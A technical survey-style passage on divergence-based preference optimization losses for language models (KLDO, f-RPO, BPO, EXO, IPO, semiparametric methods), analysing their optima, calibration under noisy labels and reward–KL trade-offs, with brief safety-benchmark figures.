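KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − log E_Q[e^T]

which is at least as tight and does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. According to Papernotes' summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, the KLDO loss is

L = −E_P[g] + log E_Q[e^g]

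The minimizer is exactly π_ref·u^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one, but the objective contains the logarithm of an average, and estimating it from a small batch introduces bias, as in the K-response losses. KLDO reduces the bias in the gradient by keeping a moving average across batches. The gradient lowers the probabilities of rejected responses in proportion to e^g, so the responses whose probabilities the policy has raised the most receive most of the correction.

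The experiments concern safety. Papernotes reports that 4.62% of the harmful requests in AdvBench succeeded against Qwen2.5-1.5B after training with DPO, 0.96% after KTO, 0.58% after BCO and 0.19% after KLDO. On another benchmark, SALAD, BCO did better than KLDO, with 45.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 49.8%. Across five models, KLDO had the best average rank at 1.4, followed by BCO at 1.6, while DPO came last at 3.8.

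Haldar and colleagues recommend training on pairs in which one response complies with the request and the other refuses it. In Papernotes' figures, switching to ordinary preference pairs lowered KLDO's overall robustness score from 92.0 to 60.8 on the Qwen model and from 95.0 to 31.1 on a Llama 3.2 model.

P and Q are fixed, and the best critics for KL and Jensen–Shannon give the same policy once a constant is free, so the sensitivity of the divergence can't explain a difference at the optimum. The summary attributes KLDO's advantage to this sensitivity, on the grounds that KL responds more than other divergences to large differences between distributions, whereas the divergence behind DPO levels off. Sensitivity may still affect the speed of training. BCO pushes a chosen response up with weight σ(−g), which shrinks as g grows, while KLDO's weight does not shrink. If refusals and compliant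 answers hardly overlap, KLDO will keep separating them long after BCO has slowed down.

### Ranked responses and f-RPO

A ranking of several responses contains more information than a single comparison. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) extend the method to rankings of k responses and call the extension f-RPO. A response can count partly as chosen and partly as rejected. The algorithm picks rank i as chosen with probability proportional to k − i, then a lower rank j as rejected with probability proportional to j − i. With five responses, the shares are as follows.

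| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chosen distribution | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Share of the rejected distribution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

The loss has the same form as before, with these mixtures as P and Q. With k = 2, it reduces to the loss for chosen and rejected responses. Haldar and colleagues prove that the best g never ranks a worse response above a better one, and that the policy's probabilities follow the same order if β is small enough to outweigh differences in the reference model's probabilities. This guarantees only the order, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the policy reaches π*.

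The proof assumes that the policy can produce the best critic, which is a stronger assumption here than in the running example. The theory also assumes that quality is continuous and the ranking has no errors. With k = 2, the odds are then u = F/(1 − F), where F is the share of responses that are worse. A response better than 99% of the others has u = 99, regardless of how much better it is.

If the candidates come from π_ref, F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probabilities needed for g = log u then add up to the integral of (F/(1 − F))^(1/β), which is infinite for every β up to 1. The experiments use β = 0.1, so under the theory's assumptions, no policy has the form the theorem gives for the KL(Q‖P) loss, and training would keep shifting probability toward the very best responses.

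In the experiments, five model configurations of different strengths answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model ranked the answers. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings in which neighboring scores differed by at least 0.5, which left 1,675 prompts for training and 369 for testing. They then trained base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the order of each trained model's average log-probabilities per token for the five answers matched the reward model's ranking. The correlation is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for a random order. PL-DPO is a version of DPO for rankings, and Mallows-RCPO is another ranking method.

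| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| PL-DPO | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| Mallows-RCPO | 0.039 | 0.467 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, KL(Q‖P) | 0.154 | 0.483 |

The f-RPO paper calls KL(Q‖P) "reverse KL", but this divergence compares rejected with chosen responses and involves neither π_θ nor π*. f-RPO had the highest correlations on both models, though the gains on the larger one were small. On that model, PL-DPO identified the top answer more often, at 30.5%, than f-RPO did with KL(Q‖P) (29.8%) or total variation (28.4%). The untrained model scored 29.3%.

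The test is also easier than it looks, because the weakest configuration's answer ranked last for 80% of the prompts before filtering. Putting the worst answer last and ordering the other four at random would give an average correlation of 0.5, higher than any result in the table.

GPT-4.1 mini compared each trained model's written answers with those of its base model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total variation version won 81.2% of comparisons and PL-DPO won 56.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the total variation version won 55.3% and PL-DPO won 48.6%. These win rates are not corrected for length.

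A comparison of six divergences on Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests that the gains do not come from the general framework. KL(Q‖P) reached a correlation of 0.165 and total variation reached 0.149, but the other four divergences scored between 0.093 and 0.105, below PL-DPO's 0.113. Jensen–Shannon and KL(Q‖P) have the same optimal critic, so the difference between them must come from limited data, the normalization constraint or the course of training.

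KL(P‖Q) came last. Its loss in f-RPO lacks the free constant that KLDO has, and its best critic is 1 + log u. To fit the extra 1 at β = 0.1, the policy would have to make every response e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more probable. This may be why KL(P‖Q) did so poorly, although Haldar and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### DPO as a Jensen–Shannon bound

DPO does not fit the scheme of comparing the distribution of chosen responses with that of rejected ones, because σ(Δ) depends on both responses. Haldar and colleagues therefore assign it a separate divergence, which becomes an ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence if the two distributions are over ordered pairs of responses instead of single responses.

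Let P(a,b) be the probability that a recorded pair has a as the winner and b as the loser, and let Q be the same distribution with the two responses swapped, so Q(a,b) = P(b,a). If m(a,b) is the chance of drawing a and b in that order, and the order of drawing doesn't matter, then

P(a,b) = 2m(a,b)·p and Q(a,b) = 2m(a,b)·(1 − p)

where p is the chance that a beats b. Under Bradley–Terry, P/Q = p/(1 − p) = exp(r(a) − r(b)).

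Now use the margin Δ(a,b) = g(a) − g(b) as the input to the Jensen–Shannon critic. With the factor of ½ restored, the bound is

JS(P,Q) ≥ ½E_P[log 2σ(Δ)] + ½E_Q[log 2σ(−Δ)]

Swapping a and b turns Q into P and reverses the sign of Δ, so the two terms on the right are equal. Their sum is E_P[log 2σ(Δ)], which is log 2 minus the DPO loss. The bound is exact when Δ equals log[p/(1 − p)], the reward gap, and π* has exactly these margins. Therefore

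min L_DPO = log 2 − JS(P,Q)

In the running example, JS(P,Q) is 0.112, so the expected loss starts at 0.693 and can fall no lower than 0.581. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between single chosen and rejected responses is smaller, at 0.053, because a chosen response is easier to tell from a rejected one when the two are shown together.

Training loss often falls below this floor. The bound holds for averages over the true distributions, but when each pair appears only once in the training data, a flexible model can fit the responses that won by chance. Its loss then approaches zero, and its estimate of the divergence approaches log 2, the value the divergence would have if winners and losers could always be told apart. The model is not fit to held-out pairs, so the loss on them gives a valid lower bound on the divergence on average.

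*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) links RLHF and DPO to a different bound, the Donsker–Varadhan bound on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It proposes a Jensen–Shannon estimator as a replacement. However, DPO is already a Jensen–Shannon estimator over pairs in labeled and swapped order.

### Bregman preference optimization

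The same construction works for other divergences. Bregman preference optimization (BPO), the method of Kim and colleagues, starts from the odds that the recorded loser would beat the recorded winner. The true odds are ρ° = (1 − p)/p, and the policy implies ρ = (1 − q)/q = e^(−Δ). For a strictly convex function h, the Bregman divergence

B_h(ρ°‖ρ) = h(ρ°) − h(ρ) − h′(ρ)(ρ° − ρ)

is the height of h at ρ° above its tangent line at ρ. It is zero only when the two odds agree.

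Nobody knows ρ° for a given pair, but apart from a constant it appears only in the term −h′(ρ)·ρ°. Since ρ° = Q/P, averaging this term over recorded pairs is the same as averaging −h′(ρ) over swapped pairs. Swapping turns ρ into 1/ρ, so the loss becomes

L_BPO = E[ρh′(ρ) − h(ρ) − h′(1/ρ)]

with the average taken over the recorded pairs. It needs no soft labels, no reward model and no estimate of Z.

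This loss is also the negative of the variational bound for the generator h, with h′(1/ρ) as the critic for a pair in labeled order. Its first two terms are the conjugate evaluated at the swapped pair's critic, because f*(f′(u)) = uf′(u) − f(u). If h(1) = 0, the minimum of the loss is −D_h(P‖Q). A policy's loss exceeds the minimum by the average Bregman divergence between the true and implied odds. For DPO, h(ρ) = ½[ρ log ρ − (1 + ρ) log(1 + ρ)], so h(1) = −log 2, which accounts for the log 2 in DPO's minimum.

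Kim and colleagues prove that every strictly convex, twice differentiable h keeps π* as the optimum. For each pair, the expected loss is smallest at ρ = ρ°, where Δ equals the reward gap. The policy can reach this value for all pairs at once because the normalizing constant cancels from Δ. The ratios between every two responses then determine the whole distribution. The proof assumes unlimited data and capacity, and a nonzero probability for every pair of responses.

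Matching chosen with rejected responses lacks this guarantee because averaging over opponents changes the reward gaps. The pairwise *f-PO* loss also lacks it for most generators, because training on hard labels shifts the loss's optimum. The variational bound, however, contains only averages under P and Q, which can be estimated correctly from hard labels.

Because Q is P with the responses swapped, D_f(P‖Q) = D_f(Q‖P) for every f. The generators u log u and −log u, which distinguish EXO from DPO in *f-PO*, also give the same BPO loss up to a constant. BPO therefore has no equivalent of the choice between forward and reverse KL.

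The method also combines with f-DPO, since replacing Δ with the f-DPO margin keeps f-DPO's optimum for every h.

### What h changes in training

Kim and colleagues take most of their examples from earlier methods for estimating density ratios. Two of these methods are special cases of Basu's power divergence, which has a parameter λ. Setting λ = 0 gives KLIEP, with loss ρ + log ρ and the KL divergence, and setting λ = 1 gives LSIF, with loss ρ² − 2/ρ and the chi-squared divergence. Kim and colleagues' own version, SBA, divides out a factor that grows with λ, so the first gradient is as large as DPO's.

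Under SBA, the weight of a pair divided by its weight at q = 0.5 is (ρ^(λ+1) + ρ^(−λ))/2. The next table compares this ratio with DPO's.

| Loss | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.98 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| SBA, λ = −½ | 9.9 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| SBA, λ = 0 (KLIEP) | 50 | 5.0 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| SBA, λ = 1 (LSIF) | 4,900 | 41 | 4.5 | 50 |

Kim and colleagues describe λ as a way to give more weight to pairs that the model already ranks confidently. The last two columns support this, but a larger λ gives even more weight to pairs that the model ranks badly. At λ = 1, a mislabeled pair at q = 0.01 would count almost 5,000 times as much as a pair at the start of training, whereas EXO almost ignores such a pair.

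With hard labels, if each pair appears once and the model can fit it separately, the KLIEP loss is e^(−Δ) − Δ, which also falls without limit as the margin Δ grows. DPO has no finite optimum either, but its gradient with respect to the margin shrinks toward zero as q approaches 1. KLIEP's gradient never falls below half its initial size, and LSIF's eventually grows exponentially with the margin. Label smoothing would give every member of the family the same finite optimum as *f-PO*. Without it, the learning rate and the length of training determine how far the margins grow, and two choices of h with the same theoretical optimum can produce quite different policies.

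## What the choice of divergence does to calibration

A forecast is calibrated if events with a stated chance of 70% happen 70% of the time. Two kinds of calibration matter in preference optimization, and a policy can do well on one and badly on the other. Win-probability calibration compares the model's win probability q with the true chance p that one response beats the other. Confidence calibration compares the probability a model gives its answers with how often those answers are correct.

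Bregman preference optimization (BPO) leads to q = p for every choice of h, but most *f-PO* losses do not when the policy is trained on hard labels. For all the generators discussed so far, the trained policy overestimates the probability that the better response will win.

### The best q under noisy labels

Suppose y₁ beats y₂ with probability p, and let Δ be the margin of y₁ over y₂. The population minimizer, which is the q with the lowest average loss over unlimited comparisons, matters whenever pairs are repeated or resemble one another. The formulas below come from a direct calculation on Han and colleagues' loss, not from a published result.

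A fraction p of the comparisons has y₁ as the winner, and the rest have y₂. At the minimum the two groups pull equally hard in opposite directions, so p · W(q) = (1−p) · W(1−q), where W is the weight of a pair. The common factor q(1−q) cancels, leaving

p · [f′((1−q)/ε) − f′(q/(1−ε))] = (1−p) · [f′(q/ε) − f′((1−q)/(1−ε))]

For a strictly convex generator, f′ is increasing, so as q increases the left side falls and the right side rises. The two sides are equal at a single q, which is above ½ whenever p is. Every such generator therefore gives the correct ranking of the two responses, but the odds differ between generators.

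For forward KL, the solution is q = ε + (1−2ε)p. Without smoothing (ε = 0), q = p, so DPO is calibrated. Smoothing with ε = 0.001 moves q by at most 0.001.

For reverse KL, the loss behind EXO, the two brackets become m − Δ and m + Δ, with m = log((1−ε)/ε) as before. The solution is

Δ = (2p−1) · log((1−ε)/ε)

The margin is linear in the win probability. With ε = 0.001 and p = 0.731, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, the margin is 3.19.

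For an alpha-divergence with α between 0 and 1,

Δ = (1/α) · log{ [p(1−ε)^α + (1−p)ε^α] / [pε^α + (1−p)(1−ε)^α] }

As ε goes to zero, this becomes logit(p)/α, where logit(p) = log[p/(1−p)]. Under Bradley–Terry, logit(p) is the reward gap, so the unsmoothed alpha loss multiplies every gap by 1/α. Replacing β with αβ in the target policy has the same effect. In the three-response example, setting α = ½ with β = 1 gives the target policy for β = 0.5.

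The Jensen–Shannon and Jeffrey conditions have to be solved numerically. The last column of the table gives the ratio of Δ to the true reward gap for nearly even pairs.

| Loss | q at p = 0.731, ε → 0 | q at p = 0.731, ε = 0.001 | q at p = 0.881, ε = 0.001 | Stretch of small gaps, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (DPO) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.880 | 1.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.860 | 0.858 | 0.989 | 1.64 |
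| Alpha, α = ½, and squared Hellinger | 0.881 | 0.865 | 0.973 | 1.88 |
| Jeffrey | 1 | 0.872 | 0.960 | 2.23 |
| Alpha, α = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.957 | 0.994 | 3.32 |
| Reverse KL (EXO) | 1 | 0.961 | 0.995 | 3.45 |

At p = 0.731, the worse response wins more than one comparison in four, but a policy at the EXO optimum implies that the worse response wins only one in 25.

Jensen–Shannon produces moderate margins for close pairs and extreme margins for lopsided ones. Without smoothing, its margin for a strong preference is about 0.69 · p/(1−p), so it grows with the odds, while DPO's grows with the log-odds. A reward gap of 3 would give a margin of about 14. Smoothing caps every margin at m, which is 6.9 for ε = 0.001.

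These margins also conflict with one another, except for those of DPO and the unsmoothed alpha losses. A policy's margin for C over A must equal its margin for C over B plus its margin for B over A. EXO's best margins for those pairs are 5.26, 3.19 and 3.19, so no policy can have all three. With pairs drawn from π_ref and β = 1, the policy (0.004, 0.062, 0.933) has the lowest average EXO loss, and it is very close to the policy DPO would reach at β = 0.32.

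### Why forward KL is the exception

Write w for the label, the probability that the loss assigns to y₁ winning. It is 1 − ε or ε for a hard label. For forward KL, the part of the loss that depends on the policy is

−w log q − (1−w) log(1−q)

This loss is linear in w, so its average over many labels equals its value at the average label, which is p without smoothing. −log u is the only smooth generator with this property, up to scale and terms that do not change the divergence.

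The reverse KL is −H(q) − q · logit(w) plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy's probability q. Because the label w is multiplied by q only through its log-odds, EXO averages the log-odds of labels, while DPO averages their probabilities. A hard label has log-odds of +m with probability p and −m otherwise, so the average is (2p−1)m. With m = 6.9 and a true reward gap of 1 (p ≈ 0.73), the average is about 3.2, more than three times the true gap.

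The difference also appears in the weights. To hold q at 0.731 when p is 0.731, each surprising result must have 2.72 times the weight of each expected one, because surprising results are 2.72 times less frequent. DPO gives them this weight, but EXO gives them only 1.34 times the weight of expected results, so the expected results push q higher. The discounting of surprising labels that protects EXO against labeling mistakes therefore directly causes its overconfidence.

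With a correct soft label, w equals p for every comparison, so there is no variation in the labels to average over and every strictly convex generator is calibrated. Pooling several raters' votes on a pair before computing the loss reduces that variation but does not eliminate it.

EXO can be better calibrated than DPO when the soft labels are noisy. Suppose the true reward gap is 1 and a reward model's estimate is 3 or −1 with equal probability. The estimates average to 1, and the margin that minimizes EXO's loss is also 1. DPO instead averages the corresponding probabilities, 0.953 and 0.269, which gives 0.611, or a margin of 0.45. DPO's forward KL therefore suits labels that are correct on average as probabilities, as honest votes are, but EXO's reverse KL is better when the scores are correct on average as rewards.

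### The counterexample for Jeffrey's divergence

Kim and colleagues had already published an example in which minimizing the pairwise *f-PO* loss does not give the original optimum. They use Jeffrey's divergence, set the labels to exactly 1 and 0, and drop the loser's term. The loss for a recorded pair is then (q−1) log q, which equals −log q^(1−q). Since q^(1−q) lies between 0 and 1, they treat it as the model's probability for the recorded result. Maximum likelihood would make q^(1−q) equal to p, so q could equal p only when p is 0 or 1.

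Their conclusion is right, but this step is wrong. The corresponding expression for the opposite result is (1−q)^q, and the two add up to more than 1 (1.41 at q = ½). For an evenly matched pair, their formula gives q ≈ 0.35, but by symmetry q must be ½. At p = 0.731, minimizing their expected loss directly gives q = 0.637, while the formula gives 0.52.

Dropping the loser's term also reverses the direction of the error. The shortened loss makes the policy underconfident, while the full loss at ε = 0.001 makes it overconfident, with q = 0.872. The dropped term contains (1−q) log[(1−q)/ε], which grows as ε shrinks, so it is not negligible even with very light smoothing. Kim and colleagues trained their *f-PO* baselines with ε = 0.001, so the overconfident version applies to their experiments.

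### The comparison with IPO

A margin linear in p is also the hallmark of identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, developed to avoid replacing preferences with rewards. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with a different reward, the chance that a response beats a random one from π_ref. If ρ is the difference in log(π_θ/π_ref) between winner and loser, without the factor β, the IPO loss for a pair is

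(ρ − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is the strength of IPO's KL penalty. For a single pair, the average loss is lowest at ρ = (2p−1)/(2τ). EXO's optimum, in the same units, is ρ = (2p−1)m/β. The two agree when τ = β/(2m), which is 0.072 for β = 1 and ε = 0.001.

The agreement holds only pair by pair. With more than two responses, IPO balances the pairs by least squares. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives from the KL-penalized objective that the resulting gap in ρ equals the gap in average win probability divided by τ. EXO weights the pairs by q(1−q), so it mostly fits the closer ones. In the running example, at the matching τ, IPO gives the policy (0.008, 0.097, 0.895), which is somewhat less concentrated than EXO's.

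IPO is designed to keep margins bounded and does not present σ of a margin as a win probability, so it should not be judged on calibration. If y₁ always beats y₂, calibration requires q = 1, and DPO without smoothing pushes the margin toward infinity however large β is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes IPO's stability to its squared loss, which penalizes log-ratios that stray too far from those of π_ref. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, reproduce the contrast with three responses, a uniform reference model and deterministic preferences. DPO keeps raising the probability of the top response, while IPO stops. EXO's margin also stops growing, but only because of the smoothing, which would bound DPO's margin too.

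Tang and colleagues treat DPO and IPO as two members of a larger family, in which one trains the margin with any standard loss for binary classification. They require only that the loss slope downward at Δ = 0, which, for convex losses, ensures that the model picks the right winner. This is a much weaker condition than calibration. The same kind of calculation as above gives these minimizers for their losses:

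| Loss as a function of Δ | Best Δ | q at p = 0.731 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | logit(p) | 0.731 |
| Savage, (1−q)² | logit(p) | 0.731 |
| Exponential, e^(−Δ) | ½ logit(p) | 0.622 |
| Squared, (Δ−1)² | 2p − 1 | 0.614 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1−Δ) | 1 whenever p > ½ | 0.731 |

The Savage loss is also calibrated, so DPO is not the only calibrated loss once we look beyond the *f-PO* family. The hinge loss gives 0.731 for every p above one half, so it gives the right value here only by coincidence.

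### Comparisons at a fixed β

A loss that stretches reward gaps has the same effect as a smaller β. An experiment that changes f but keeps β fixed therefore changes both the divergence and the temperature of the resulting policy.

Tang and colleagues give a formula for the temperature part. Near Δ = 0, a loss L with coefficient β behaves like the squared loss with coefficient β · |L″(0)/L′(0)|. The ratio is ½ for DPO and 1/m, or 0.145, for EXO at ε = 0.001. At the same β, DPO therefore holds the policy to the reference model 3.45 times as strongly as EXO does. This factor equals the stretch in the last column of the first table.

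Kim and colleagues ran all their dialogue comparisons at β = 0.1. For nearly even pairs, the EXO optimum at that setting corresponds to DPO with β = 0.029, and the Jensen–Shannon optimum to DPO with β = 0.061. Ranking their *f-PO* models from highest to lowest entropy gives almost the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest stretch, with only the two most extreme losses, EXO and α = 0.1, swapped. A mode-seeking account would predict much the same order, so results at a single β are not enough to separate the two explanations. The BPO losses all have the same optimum as DPO, so comparing them with DPO avoids this confound, although training speed still varies.

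The two effects can be separated by sweeping β for each loss and comparing policies at the same distance from π_ref. Tang and colleagues did this for six classification losses on a summarization task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps and evaluated it every 2,000. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best at β around 1, and most of the others at around 10. But the peak win rates were similar and occurred at a similar KL to the reference model. Testing only β = 1 would therefore have shown a difference between losses that mostly disappears when β is tuned.

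The formula for small margins only partly explains these results. It gives the exponential and squared losses the same ratio, yet the exponential loss peaked at the larger β. Tang and colleagues point to a difference in the tails, where the squared loss pushes a large margin back down while the exponential and logistic losses keep raising it. The sweep also did not include EXO or the other *f-PO* losses with bounded tails, so it does not show that their differences would disappear too.

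At the optimum, an unsmoothed alpha loss trained with β/α gives exactly the same policy as DPO with β. No single β makes EXO match DPO in this way, because EXO's stretch falls from 3.45 for nearly even pairs to 2.63 at a reward gap of 2.

### Confidence and accuracy

Even a policy with q = p for every pair may be far more confident in its answers than it should be. The margin measures how much training has changed the odds between two responses, which doesn't by itself determine how often the policy generates each one. Suppose y₁ has a reward 1 higher than y₂, but π_ref makes y₂ five times as probable. At β = 1, the target policy has q = 0.731 in favor of y₁ but still generates y₂ 1.8 times as often as y₁. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the same observation about IPO, where a policy with zero loss still gives the worse response a higher probability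 if the reference model favored it strongly enough.

Wang and colleagues studied confidence calibration for f-DPO, which changes the penalty that keeps the policy near π_ref, so their results do not concern the choice between, say, DPO and EXO. Every version of f-DPO gives calibrated win probabilities if q is computed from that version's own margin, but the resulting policies spread their probability differently.

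They measure calibration by expected calibration error, which is the absolute difference between the policy's confidence and its accuracy at that confidence, averaged over all answers. The policy samples an answer ŷ with confidence π_θ(ŷ|x), and its accuracy at confidence c is the fraction of answers with that confidence that are correct. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.1. The more usual definition takes ŷ to be the most probable answer instead of a random sample.

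Their theorem limits how much this error can differ between two policies that are close to each other. For KL and for Jensen–Shannon, the limits are

ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ E_x[2√(2 KL(π₁‖π₂))]

ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ E_x[4√(2 JS(π₁,π₂))]

If π₂ is a well-calibrated reference model, a fine-tuned policy that stays near it should also be well calibrated. The proof bounds the difference in error by the total variation between the policies, then uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the total variation by KL.

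The theorem is false as stated. Take a question whose correct answer is always "yes". A policy that says "yes" or "no" with equal probability always has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its calibration error is zero. A second policy says "yes" with probability 0.51. It is right whenever its confidence is 0.51 and wrong whenever its confidence is 0.49, so its calibration error is 0.49. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.0002, and at that divergence the theorem says their calibration errors can differ by at most 0.04.

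The mistake is in the first step of the proof, which uses the accuracy of each answer separately instead of the accuracy of all answers with the same confidence. The bound holds for the stricter error that results, which measures whether the probability of each answer to each prompt is right, but it is too loose to be of much use. No calibration error can exceed 1, and the KL bound reaches 1 at a divergence of 0.125. In the running example, the divergence of π* from π_ref is 0.323, and the bound is 1.6.

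Wang and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues with each of six penalties: the two directions of KL, Jensen–Shannon, and alpha-divergences at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For each penalty, they tried β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and tracked calibration error during training. The error rose over time, but it rose less with a larger β. They connect this rise with OpenAI's report that RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated.

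This test used a binary version of the task, in which the model's confidence in the chosen and rejected responses was its score for each, exponentiated and normalized. If the scores are the policy's own log-probabilities, as the description suggests, a large part of the effect of β follows from the definition of the target. For example, if π_ref makes two responses equally probable, and they have a reward gap of 1 and a true win probability of 0.731, the target policy under the usual KL penalty gives the better one probability 0.752 at β = 0.9, 0.966 at β = 0.3 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. A policy trained perfectly at β = 0.1 would therefore look badly overconfident on this test, even though its q is exactly right. Averaging scores over the length of a response would reduce this effect but not remove it.

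Wang and colleagues conclude that divergence constraints directly influence calibration error. Their curves support this for the strength of the penalty but are weaker evidence about its shape, because the same β does not give different penalties the same strength.

### When Bradley–Terry is the wrong link

The link is the function that turns a reward gap into a win probability, and Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic one. If people's choices follow another link, DPO's target is still the right p for each pair, but the rewards inferred from it are wrong.

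Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, tests DPO against a link that mixes two shifted logistic curves:

p = ½σ(4(gap − s)) + ½σ(4(gap + s))

At s = 0 this is an ordinary logistic link. At s = 1.5, small differences in reward hardly affect the choice and large ones nearly decide it. A gap of 1 gives p = 0.56, and a gap of 2 gives p = 0.94. To match those probabilities, DPO would need margins of 0.24 and 2.76. But if C is one unit better than B and B is one unit better than A, the margin for C over A has to be 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, not 2.76. So no policy can have q = p for all three pairs, even with unlimited data and correct labels.

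Kallus drops the assumption about the link and requires only that it be the same increasing function for every pair. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, p depends on a pair only through the difference in f′(π/π_ref) between the two responses. For KL, this is the difference in log-ratios in DPO's margin. Economists call this a single-index model because p is an unknown function of a single number for each pair.

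When the link function is unknown, the preference data cannot determine β. Doubling every margin and stretching the link function to match produces the same win probabilities, so the data determine the margins only up to scale. Kallus therefore defines the goal as the policy with the highest reward among those whose average divergence from π_ref is at most κ. This policy does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

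The data can determine the margins up to scale because margins must add up across responses. With only two responses, any increasing curve would fit. With three or more, and enough variety in the comparisons, a nonlinear transformation of the margins would break additivity, so they can only be rescaled. Additivity also prevents EXO's nonlinearly transformed margins from all fitting one policy.

After training, Kallus searches for the scale b that makes the policy's divergence from π_ref equal κ on a sample of prompts. For KL, the rescaled policy is proportional to π_ref^(1−1/b) · π_θ^(1/b), so b = 1 leaves the trained policy unchanged. Estimating the scale from m prompts adds an error of roughly 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor. It is hard to sample exactly from a rescaled language model, so in practice Kallus mixes the two models' scores for each next token, which is accurate when the models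 are close. Rescaling in this way would also remove the temperature difference between DPO and an unsmoothed alpha loss, since their margins differ only in scale at the optimum.

Kallus proposes three ways to learn the margins:

- PSPO fits the best increasing curve to the current margins and trains the policy with that curve in place of σ, alternating between the two.
- OSPO estimates the curve by regressing the recorded choices on the margins. Errors in the estimated curve affect the policy only to second order.
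- RSPO does not estimate a curve. It compares pairs with other pairs and asks that the margin be higher where y₁ won than where y₂ won. In practice, it minimizes log(1 + exp(−s_i − s_j)) over pairs i and j, where s is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. DPO minimizes log(1 + exp(−s_i)).

Kallus proves that all three approach the optimal policy as data accumulate, assuming that the policy class contains it and that the link is the same everywhere. The guarantee for PSPO doesn't include a convergence rate. For one fairly rich policy class, the error of OSPO shrinks as n^(−1/4) and that of RSPO as n^(−1/12), up to logarithmic factors. The RSPO theorem covers exact ranking, whereas the experiments use a smooth loss.

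The simulated experiment had ten possible responses per prompt, 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 repetitions. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As s grew to 1.5, DPO's reward at a fixed KL budget declined. RSPO was more robust at first but declined too, which Kallus attributes to the logistic function in RSPO's loss. PSPO did worse overall but hardly changed with s, and OSPO was best throughout.

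A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on 5,000 prompts, each with two responses from the reference model. A reward model scored the responses, and a simulated labeler chose between them using the same family of links. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from logistic, and the new methods held up better. But OSPO and PSPO were noisy, and RSPO was the most stable of the three. Because the experiment was repeated only four times, Kallus recommends reading the result qualitatively.

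Both experiments used only KL, so they do not test whether another generator would be less sensitive to a wrong link. They also used simulated labelers. Real labelers may violate the remaining assumption as well. For example, they may be more erratic on technical questions than on simple ones, in which case the link would differ between prompts.

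## Experiments on reward, diversity and distance from the reference model

A new loss can produce a model with higher reward than a DPO model for two reasons. It may use the preference data better, so the model gains more reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Or it may just move the model farther from the reference model, which DPO would also do at a smaller β. Most published comparisons hold β fixed and report only win rates, so readers can't use them to tell these two cases apart.

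### The best reward at a given distance

For any policy π, we can choose β so that the target policy π* is equally far from the reference model, meaning KL(π*‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π_ref). Since π* maximizes average reward minus β times this KL, and the KL is the same for both policies, π can't have a higher average reward than π*. As β varies, the target policies trace the reward–KL frontier, a curve that gives the highest possible average reward at each distance from the reference model. A policy trained with any loss lies on or below this curve.

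In the three-response example at β = 1, DPO's optimum has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL of 0.32. EXO's optimum with hard labels and ε = 0.001 has a reward of 1.93 and a KL of 1.32. DPO reaches the same reward and KL as EXO when β is lowered to 0.32, so the two optima at β = 1 are different points on the same curve of reward against KL. Comparing only their rewards would make EXO look much better than DPO.

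Changing the penalty for distance from the reference model can put the optimum slightly below the curve. With the penalty KL(π_ref‖π) at β = 1, f-DPO's optimum has a reward of 1.353 at a KL of 0.340, where the curve reaches 1.367. The optimum falls short because distance along the curve is KL(π‖π_ref), while this version of f-DPO penalizes KL(π_ref‖π).

### EXO on movie reviews

Ji and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. The reward was the log-odds of positive sentiment according to a classifier. Because the classifier also decided the winner of each training pair, this was the true reward by construction, or "oracle reward". They saved checkpoints during training, sampled four continuations for each of 512 review openings, and plotted average reward against KL to the reference model.

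EXO achieved higher reward than DPO at the same KL, by a large margin when both learned from preference pairs. EXO also did better than the forward KL version of DPO when both learned from a fitted reward model, using K = 4 or 8 responses per prompt. In that setting it also beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for RLHF. These results are the best evidence that the choice of divergence can improve the trade-off between reward and KL itself, because comparing policies at equal KL removes most of the effect of β.

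The comparison used only one β, 0.1, for both losses, and DPO might have come closer to the frontier with a different β. The points on the curves are checkpoints from partway through training, which are generally not target policies for any β.

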